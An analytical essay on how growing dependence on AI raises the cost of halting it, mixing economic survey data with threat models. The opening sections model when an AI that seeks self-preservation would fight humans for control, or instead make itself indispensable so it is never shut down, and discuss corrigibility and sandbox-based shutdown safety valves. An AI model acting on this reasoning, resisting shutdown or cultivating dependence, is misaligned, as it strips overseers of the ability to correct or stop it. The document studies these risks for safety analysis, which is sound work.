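Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice between cooperating with people and seizing control from them. The system earns 1 unit of reward for every time step it keeps running. At each step, people shut it down with probability s. The system can instead fight at the start, paying a one-time cost K and giving up that step's reward. Fighting always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown forever. The system counts a reward one step in the future as worth γ times the same reward now. (Saklakov writes p for s and C for K, but those letters already stand for the probability of danger and the cost of halting.)

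A system that never fights expects a total reward of 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)). One that fights immediately gets γ/(1 − γ) − K. Fighting is therefore better for the system when

K < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

In Saklakov's example, γ is 0.99 and s is 1 percent. The right-hand side is then 99 − 50.25, or 48.75, so the system would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate the risk.

Saklakov does not model dependence. The most obvious effect of dependence would be to lower s, because people will order shutdowns less often when they have more to lose from them. The table shows the formula's results for lower values of s, with γ held at 0.99.

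| Chance of shutdown per step (s) | Expected reward without fighting | Highest cost at which fighting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | fighting never pays |

A system that people will almost certainly keep has little to gain from a fight. If it can cut its chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent by deepening reliance, it gains about 41 steps' worth of reward. Deepening reliance is better for the system than fighting whenever fighting would reduce its reward by at least 8 units more. Since the system may build reliance just by doing its job, it could lose almost no reward by doing so.

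But dependence could also make fighting easier, since a system that already runs hospitals and power grids has less left to seize. Suppose K is 60 at first. With s at 1 percent, the system doesn't fight. If dependence then cuts s to 0.1 percent and K to 5, fighting becomes worthwhile, because 5 is below the new limit of 8. Whether dependence prevents a fight depends on whether s or K falls faster. Saklakov also acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made a takeover easier or more likely to succeed. Growing reliance might do both, so a system that behaves well for a time could be either avoiding a fight or preparing for one.

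Saklakov then argues that peace is unstable if the system would lose nothing by fighting, because people will foresee the attack and shut the system down first. This argument assumes that people are better off shutting it down. If the system is indispensable, they gain nothing by doing so, even when they are certain that an attack is coming.

### Objections and replies

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* disputes the inference that a system will seek survival because survival would help with one of its goals. A system may have many goals, including respect for people's preferences, and something that serves one goal may set back the others. It may also prefer to keep running when nobody has asked it to stop, yet prefer to stop once asked, because the request suggests that continuing could do harm. The paper compares such a system to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it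 on command.

This objection works better against open resistance than against deliberate reliance. Refusing to shut down plainly conflicts with respecting people's wishes, while being useful seems to fulfill them. A system with mostly decent goals could therefore make itself indispensable without facing any conflict. If people depend on it enough, they never ask it to shut down, so its willingness to obey makes no difference. An early definition of corrigibility, meaning a system's openness to correction, also required the system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down. Deliberate reliance would violate that requirement, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets aside.

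Still, a system that would stop when asked is much less frightening than one that would not. The argument depends on a system that tries to make people rely on it and would also do serious harm, and the paper identifies gaps in the case for expecting both.

A more practical doubt is that reliance may take years to build, while developers replace their models every few months. Chin reports that Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, thinks current models cannot plan independently well enough to carry out a meaningful strategy of self-preservation. That assessment may soon be out of date. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into another company's systems. But an intrusion takes much less time than making a country dependent.

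In Saklakov's formula, routine replacement greatly reduces how much a model gains from making people less likely to shut it down as dangerous. If developers retire the model with a probability of 5 percent per step, however much people rely on it, then cutting the chance of a safety shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is worth only about 2 steps of reward to the model, compared with 41 without routine replacement.

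One possible reply is that a model's aims might concern the world rather than its own survival, in which case it could build reliance for its successors to use. This works only if the successors share its aims, which developers may have changed in training. Another reply is that no model has to plan. Lo and Zhao point out that AI systems whose behavior leads to more copies can become more common over successive generations without intending to. If customers keep the models they would find hardest to give up, and developers imitate those models, habits that build reliance could spread. This answers the doubt about planning, but it means dropping the claim that the system acts on purpose. The process then looks much like ordinary adoption, with selection among models as an additional cause.

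Rival systems pose a different difficulty, because if another supplier can do the work equally well, the hospital loses only the cost of switching when it removes a misaligned system. The system would have to make itself much harder to replace, perhaps by producing work that only it could maintain. Making people dependent on AI in general would protect its rivals just as much. Lo and Zhao find the same problem with helpfulness: a line of AI systems that benefits people bears the burden of doing so, while its competitors share in the benefits. Rivals give the hospital less protection if they are misaligned too, and Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems might cooperate as well as compete.

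A system that survives by being useful has to stay useful. Carlsmith agrees that this is an important constraint, since nobody will deploy a system that obviously fails to do what they want. But he thinks usefulness will also tempt people to deploy dangerous systems. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them, even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance.

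Lo and Zhao examine when this constraint would produce good behavior. In their model, copies of an AI system share software and computing resources, so one failure can hit many of them at once, and people then help restore them. If people favor the copies that have been helpful, helpfulness works as insurance against such failures. This benefit disappears if people can't recognize reliably enough which systems have helped them, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves. Even if some helpful behavior persists, it may not be enough for humans to survive.

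Dependence weakens this insurance because it leaves people less free to choose what to restore. A hospital that cannot run its emergency department without a system will restart it after an outage, whatever the managers think of how it behaves. People who depend on a system will also tolerate more harm from it. With q at 0.8 and C at 8, people who are certain that a system is harmful should stop it once the harm exceeds 10. If C has risen to 40, they should tolerate harm of up to 50. Usefulness therefore constrains a system most at the start, when people can still do without it.

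### Dependence on a system that seeks its own shutdown

People would still depend on an AI that had no motive to preserve itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its second choice. The AI runs in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between the two. Any ability dangerous enough to worry the developers should also let the AI escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off before doing harm. For instance, the developers might set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it manages to visit the site.

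A system whose goal is to be shut down has no reason to make itself indispensable. People may come to depend on it anyway. If it then finds a way to shut itself down, they face the full disruption at a time they did not choose, possibly with no warning and no danger that would have justified the shutdown.

The obvious remedy is to go back to an earlier, less capable version that never escaped, but this may fail if the AI got out because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, since older versions could use the discovery too. The paper suggests designing the ways out so that an AI finds them either immediately or never. An escape would then reveal the problem before people had come to rely on the AI. If the design fails, people could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, but doing so before learning why it got out would defeat the purpose of the safety valve.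 Waiting for that explanation will be harder the more people depend on the AI.

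## The view that dependence on AI stays replaceable

On the third view, people may rely heavily on AI but mostly not on any particular system, and they adopt it slowly enough to stay in control. A hospital that can move to an equally good AI system next week, for example, has little reason to keep one that may be dangerous. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while institutions adapted. They do not estimate C, the cost of halting AI, but much of their argument implies that C will stay manageable.

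### Slow adoption and control by organizations

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption is slower because firms must reorganize their work and products must be shown to be safe. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as who will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Buyers have reason to be careful. One tool for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

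They also cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. That figure is more than two years old, and hours of use can understate dependence, as they do for the invented hospital's scan reader. The view has changed little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think organizations will limit how fast society changes. In a November 2026 test listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, which gives their view some support.

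Their main historical comparison, the electrification of factories, is less reassuring. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. After that, an owner could not return to steam without rebuilding again. If the adoption of AI follows the same course, people have decades to prepare a fallback, but the cost of halting may rise steeply once firms reorganize around AI.

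Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot tried to steal paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted a similar system with a factory. Firms can also restrict each system to the data and tools it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will take most of these precautions out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and that regulation should cover the rest. They point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that fell behind its safer rival Waymo partly because it lost its license. Regulators could take Cruise's cars off the road with little disruption to passengers, who had other ways to travel.

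AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without their institutions' involvement. This weakens the claim about control more than the claim about cost. Managers cannot withdraw a tool they don't know about, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has still written the plan. The group's other example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner evidently found it easy to take Grok down, but soon restored it despite the fault, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

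### What it costs to lose one supplier

Suppose a task is worth 100 to a firm when the best model does it, 95 with the second-best model and 60 with no AI. Removing the best model costs the firm 5, while a halt costs it 40. With L at 100 and q at 0.8, as before, removal is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 6.25 percent, and a halt once it exceeds 50 percent. Starting from a probability of 1 percent, the firm needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 6.6 to justify removal and 99 to justify a halt.

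The argument depends on the best model being only slightly better than the next. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Akash Kapur (2026) argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that behave and perform alike, and that customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. Software that routes requests to any supplier removes most of the technical work of switching. Even the Pentagon has changed AI suppliers. Many firms already use several at once, which *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper on competition in the AI market, attributes to a fear of being locked in.

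Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download such a model and keep running it, whatever happens to its developer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A hospital could therefore keep a substitute model on site.

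Keeping a replacement is also becoming cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) gives an example from Epoch's work. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. By mid-2026, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

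If the invented hospital pays $130,000 a year to run its ranking model, then a year later an equally capable substitute might cost $10,000. This assumes that the cost of AI for hospital work falls as fast as it does on Epoch's five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games. The rate differs widely even between mathematics tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that costs fall 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.23-fold on another. Tabarrok adds that the leading companies' own models are getting cheaper too, so open models are less of a threat to those companies than they seem. Customers may then have little reason to try an open substitute before they need it.

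Falling AI prices do not make nurses or radiologists cheaper, and they encourage firms to give AI more work. Competition can therefore keep the cost of a removal low while the cost of a halt rises, as in the firm's figures.

| Situation | Best model | Second-best model | No AI | Cost of removal | Cost of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 95 | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| Both models improve | 200 | 195 | 60 | 5 | 140 |
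| Workers also lose skill | 200 | 195 | 30 | 5 | 170 |

Even removing a single model may not stay cheap. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to escape competition between similar models by selling products that are harder to leave, because they can accumulate a customer's documents, working procedures and conversation history. At the extreme, an AI worker that belongs to every team in a company learns things nobody has written down, and becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless its makers let customers move that knowledge elsewhere. If rebuilding that knowledge costs the firm 30, removing the best model costs 35 instead of 5, almost as much as today's halt. Narayanan and Kapur want rules on portability before this happens. This warning from one of the view's leading proponents seriously qualifies the substitution argument.

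### Stopping part of the work

People can also respond to a warning without stopping everything. They can limit how many requests a system handles, suspend its riskiest uses, or return to an older model. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply, rather than banning automated trading. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar devices for AI, along with fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state and designs that let people reverse what a system has done.

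If an older model is worth 85 to the firm, going back to it costs 15, and the evidence threshold is about 19 percent instead of 50. But going back works only if the older model doesn't have the same fault. Throttling suits harms that grow with use, such as bad advice to patients, but is much weaker against a system that could do its damage in one attempt.

The firm can lose even less by suspending only some uses. Suppose that suspending AI agents able to act without approval would lose it only 6 of the 40 it would lose in a full halt, and would be 70 percent as likely to prevent the harm. The firm should suspend the agents once the probability of danger passes about 11 percent. After that, stopping everything else would lose it another 34 and avoid at most another 24 in expected harm. It should therefore not go on to a full halt even if it is certain of the danger, though certainty would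 justify a full halt if that were the only option.

Partial halts make it easier to act on weak evidence and harder to justify stopping everything. That is good if the partial measure deals with most of the danger, as it does here. The result also depends on the size of the harm, L. If L were 10,000 instead of 100, the firm should stop everything once the probability of danger passed about 1.4 percent. Officials may have the legal power to throttle or suspend a system, but they need to know which uses are dangerous.

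### Electricity, banking and software

People depend on electricity, banks and software so much that losing any of them for a month would be a disaster, but few would say they have lost control of them. Hospitals keep generators, regulators supervise banks, and software companies fix bugs in programs that millions of people keep using. People who hold the third view expect societies to manage AI in much the same way.

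Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is the computer worm, a program that spreads itself through networks. Worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by releasing fixes faster, building safer browsers and paying people to report security flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against attackers who use AI.

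Resilience also requires variety. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a few dominant AI models would create the same weakness. This is partly why they oppose restricting powerful AI to a handful of developers.

The comparison with electricity shows that a society can live safely with a technology even if halting it would do serious harm, but it doesn't show that halting AI would do little harm. Nobody needs to shut off all electricity, because its faults are usually local and a hospital with a generator can wait for repairs. The generator would not help if electricity itself were the danger, since it would have to be shut off too.

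### A danger common to every supplier

The main reply to the third view is that frontier AI models may all be dangerous in the same way. A halt then removes the substitutes along with the system that prompted the warning, and the firm loses 40 instead of 5. Some of the evidence for easy substitution is also evidence for a shared fault. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the leading companies have adopted each major training method at nearly the same time, which helps explain why their models are so similar. If one of those methods produces misaligned systems, it has probably done so at every company that uses it.

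If the second-best model has a 20 percent chance of sharing the fault, switching to it prevents the harm with a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the evidence threshold for removal rises only from 6.25 to about 7.8 percent. If that chance is 90 percent, the threshold rises to 62.5 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent required for a halt.

Downloadable weights make the difficulty worse because people could keep running their copies during a halt, though the weights are an excellent fallback when one company fails. If those copies cut q from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for the firm's halt would rise from 50 to 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously favor such releases because they think it is more urgent to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling AI. They also want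 policymakers to be ready to change course.

People who hold this view can answer that halting frontier AI would leave older software in place. Narayanan and Kapoor found that hospitals and courts often use simple statistical tools, and a halt would barely affect those that do. This is a good answer as long as those fields are slow to adopt frontier AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the probabilities in these calculations. They think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy, because there are no similar past events and no precise models. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm, particularly when a less restrictive measure would work.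 These are fair objections to false precision, but people must still choose whether to halt a system, and those who leave it running are acting as if the probability of danger were below the threshold, even if they never estimate it.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with their critics that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misaligned systems, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both sides opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. If firms and governments followed that advice, a halt would be much less disruptive, even if every model shared a fault.

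Both sides also accepted that the third view would have failed if, within a decade, developers built and deployed strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) likewise defends the view only until some discontinuity, which self-improving AI might cause. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself, and to do so very quickly but without a sudden jump. It thinks the most important adopters will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow, controlled adoption is weakest for these adopters, since their analysis leaves out military AI.

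## How fast the cost of a halt is growing

The annual doubling of C, the cost of a halt, in the race between evidence and cost was only an assumption. Nobody publishes an estimate of C, and published statistics on AI mostly count users. That count can rise quickly while C hardly changes, because a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up emails counts the same as a firm whose AI agents write all its software.

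A better estimate multiplies the share of firms that use AI by the share of their work they do with it, and then by the value AI adds to that work. This gives the gross value that a halt would take away, from which we subtract whatever people, older software and other fallbacks could recover. Statistical offices measure the share of firms fairly well, and surveys of workers give a rough idea of hours and value. Almost nobody measures what fallbacks could recover, although it can affect the growth of C more than everything else in the estimate.

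### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) shows the share answering yes rising from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows that under the new wording the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent eleven months later, an increase of 42 percent. Among health care and social assistance businesses, it rose by 52 percent, from 18.1 to 27.6 percent.

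These averages count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 percent when weighted by employment. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

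Growth rates from this survey should be treated with care because no single wording of the question covers the past 24 months. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the same data that the employment-weighted share had recently fallen by a percentage point, to 11 percent, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses. Less than a year later, those businesses were reporting steady gains, but in answer to the broader question. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI."

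Other sources give very different levels of adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data from the company Ramp and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. A country could report 18 percent or 69 percent, depending on whom it asked and what it counted, with no difference in C.

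Counts of government uses of AI have the same weakness, because they count each use once regardless of how hard it would be to halt. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in their 2024 inventories, over twice as many as the year before. A chatbot that summarizes memos and a program that helps decide disability claims may each count as one use, though an agency could do without the chatbot for far longer.

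### Hours of work that depend on AI

The closest thing to a measurement of C comes from a quarterly survey of American workers. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Averaged over all employed adults, including those who don't use AI, the extra time was 1.41 percent of working hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17 percent, or 52 minutes of a 40-hour week, in the second quarter of 2026.

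This is a rise of 54 percent in 18 months, or about 33 percent a year. Over the latest 12 months, the rise was only about 20 percent. Hours saved would double in about two and a half years at the faster rate and in almost four at the slower one. Both rates are well below the yearly doubling assumed in the race.

People are saving more time because they use AI more, and apparently not because each hour with it has become more valuable. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week grew from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of working hours spent using it grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Dividing hours saved by hours assisted gives a saving of roughly 20 minutes per hour of use, and that ratio has not risen.

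If a country's workers earn $15 trillion a year, close to the American total, the saved hours are worth roughly $325 billion a year, or $27 billion a month. A three-month halt would then cost about $81 billion if no fallback reduced the loss. With q at 0.8 and the $2.26 trillion blackout loss from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the evidence threshold would be about 4.5 percent. This comparison understates the relative cost of a halt, because the blackout loss covers both Europe and the United States, while the $81 billion covers only the United States.

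Poleg points out in *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* that workers may overlook small savings and may also credit AI with time they would have saved anyway, so their estimates could be too low or too high. The survey's design probably also hides the heaviest dependence. Its highest answer is more than four extra hours, so a programmer whose agents save 30 hours a week gives the same answer as one whose agents save five. The survey also covers only what workers do with generative AI themselves, so it would leave out the invented hospital's scan reader, which matters most when no radiologist is there.

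### What fallbacks could recover

Most of the people who could take work back from AI still have their jobs. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. These figures are less reassuring because about four in five firms were not using AI at all. If every firm that reported a decrease was using AI, about one in nine firms using AI had cut jobs.

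Even that calculation relies too much on the answers. When the Bureau first asked the question two years earlier, 5.4 percent of firms reported an effect on employment, although only about 5 percent were using AI. Some firms must have attributed changes to AI that they did not report using. With percentages this small, a few confused respondents can outweigh the real effect.

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the past three years. Over the next three, the surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. That cut is small for an economy, but the lost jobs will probably be ones that AI has taken over, and employers would need to fill those jobs if AI were halted.

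Use is also uneven within occupations, which would make a halt less disruptive. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's account of the study. But at least half use it in only 40 percent of occupations, and for less than 3 percent of job tasks. So in many offices, some workers still do without AI the same work that their colleagues do with it.

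Workers who have rebuilt their jobs around AI would have the most difficulty returning to their old methods. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, put only 2 percent of the workforce it tracks in this group in the second quarter of 2026. The group had grown by 36 percent in one quarter, from 1,739 people to 2,369. At that rate it would more than triple in a year, but one quarter's growth in so small a group is weak evidence of a trend. None of these surveys measures how much of AI's work the remaining staff could do, or how much their skills have declined.

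### Software and AI research

Reliance is deepest among the people who write software and build AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that workers in computer and mathematical occupations spent 15.1 percent of their hours using generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the average for all workers. That share was 9.2 percent at the end of 2024, so it grew by about two-thirds in 18 months. But it had fallen back to 9.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so any growth rate depends heavily on the starting date.

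AI's share of new code at Google rose from 50 percent in autumn 2025 to 75 percent in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers must approve the AI-generated code. In a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

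The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to what a company would lose without it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the work as a whole. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in those weeks or a "major factor" can be too small to cause a significant overall acceleration.

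OpenAI has tracked how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better task selection may explain part of the improvement. Success rates varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

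The most useful OpenAI figure for estimating C comes from a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten, this implies that losing the agents for that long would be at least as bad as losing four colleagues. The trade was hypothetical, and few other workplaces have organized themselves around agents to the same degree.

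A separate estimate, based on evidence from Anthropic, gives a similar figure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up. On those numbers, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, so removing it would slow Anthropic's progress by about 38 percent. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, so the slowdown could be anything from 7 to 52 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

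Measures of activity grow much faster than this. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. Using that share to measure dependence would imply that C at Anthropic grew more than 25-fold in six months, while the company's measured pace of progress roughly doubled.

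A lab that lost its agents would slow down a good deal, but it could still do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent frontier models could discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published method's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

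People could also disagree about how much of that slowdown belongs in C. If a government halts frontier AI because the next models may be dangerous, slower progress toward those models is part of what it wants. Managers at a lab would count the delay as a loss, and so might patients waiting for a drug that better AI could help find. Nearly everyone would count it as a loss if programmers who had relied on agents could no longer repair ordinary software, such as the hospital's billing program, as quickly.

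### Outages as small experiments

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT failed for many of its users for more than ten hours. Bick and colleagues' figures for that quarter imply that even if every generative AI system had been unavailable for a full eight-hour working day, the average loss would have been less than nine minutes per worker, too little to show up in national statistics. Users could also switch to a rival chatbot, so the outage was more like losing one supplier than a halt.

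A failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, came a little closer to a halt. It cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours on 18 November 2025. A firm that paid for one as a backup for the other was no better protected, because both depended on Cloudflare.

People mostly get through a few hours without AI by waiting. If the invented hospital's note-writing system fails for three hours, doctors have to type about 250 notes themselves, which takes some 12 extra hours in total. They can share the work and stay late, or leave less urgent notes until morning. In a three-month halt, the extra typing comes to 9,000 hours. The hospital would need a dozen more doctors every day, and postponing the work would only lengthen the queue.

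Some costs of a halt appear only after the first hours. A nurse can work a double shift once, but not every day for a month. Software that only AI can maintain is unlikely to break on the first day, and hospitals don't compete for temporary staff when they expect the service to return by evening.

Estimates based on outages may overstate other costs. Outages come without warning, whereas a government could announce a halt weeks ahead and let hospitals prepare. People also find workarounds, so the daily loss might fall after the first month. If we multiply the cost of an hour's outage by the number of hours in three months, we therefore can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

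### Money already invested

A halt would also affect people who have never used AI, through their savings and pensions. The Economist wrote in 2025 that the strength of demand for AI had implications for trillions of dollars of spending, but most of that sum does not belong in C.

Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data center and earns $2 billion a year from it. The $10 billion is already spent whether or not a halt follows. A year's halt would cost the company $2 billion in income, but the hours-saved estimate is already meant to include the value of the services customers buy with that money. Adding the fall in the company's share price would count the same loss again. If the company borrowed to build the data center and cannot repay, its lenders bear some of the loss instead of its shareholders, but the total does not increase.

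The total cost of a halt grows if failing loans bring down lenders that also finance other businesses, or if construction and chip workers lose their jobs and cannot quickly find new ones. Suppose that building data centers contributes one percentage point of a country's 2 percent growth. Stopping construction would halve growth at first, even though an unfinished data center serves no customers. The loss would shrink as workers and money moved into other projects.

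This part of C depends more on investors' expectations than on present use. The Economist reported that use was slipping in late 2025 while investors expected it to soar. The financial cost of a halt can therefore rise in a year when firms and hospitals become no more dependent on AI. Shareholders lose money first, then lenders, and taxpayers may also lose some if a government rescues the banks.

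### How C can grow faster than use

Suppose AI does work worth $100,000 a month for the invented hospital, and fallbacks could recover $60,000 of this in a halt. C is then $40,000 a month. Over the next two years, the hospital doubles its use of AI, to $200,000 worth of work a month, while the amount its fallbacks could recover falls by a third.

The new value of C depends on what "shrink by a third" means. If the fallback is older software that can handle any volume of work, it might recover 40 percent of the value instead of 60 percent, so C rises to $120,000. If the fallback is a group of nurses, who can handle only a limited volume, losing a third of them cuts what they can recover from $60,000 to $40,000, and C rises to $160,000. C has therefore tripled or quadrupled while use has doubled, and the evidence threshold rises in the same proportion as C if L and q stay the same.

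The table repeats the calculation for hospitals that start with weaker or stronger fallbacks.

| Share recovered at the start | C at the start | C later, if fallbacks recover a third less of each dollar | C later, if fallbacks can do a third less work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $70,000 | $160,000 (2.3 times) | $180,000 (2.6 times) |
| 60% | $40,000 | $120,000 (3 times) | $160,000 (4 times) |
| 90% | $10,000 | $80,000 (8 times) | $140,000 (14 times) |

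The cost of a halt, C, grows fastest at the best-prepared hospital because it had the most fallback capacity to lose. That hospital still ends with a lower cost than the others, so a high growth rate alone is a poor sign of how hard a halt has become.

The same arithmetic makes any growth rate for a whole country very uncertain. If hours saved rise by 20 percent in a year and fallbacks keep recovering the same share of the value, C also rises by 20 percent. If that share instead falls from 90 to 85 percent over the year, C rises by 80 percent, a rate that would double it in about 14 months. No survey described here could detect such a small change in fallbacks.

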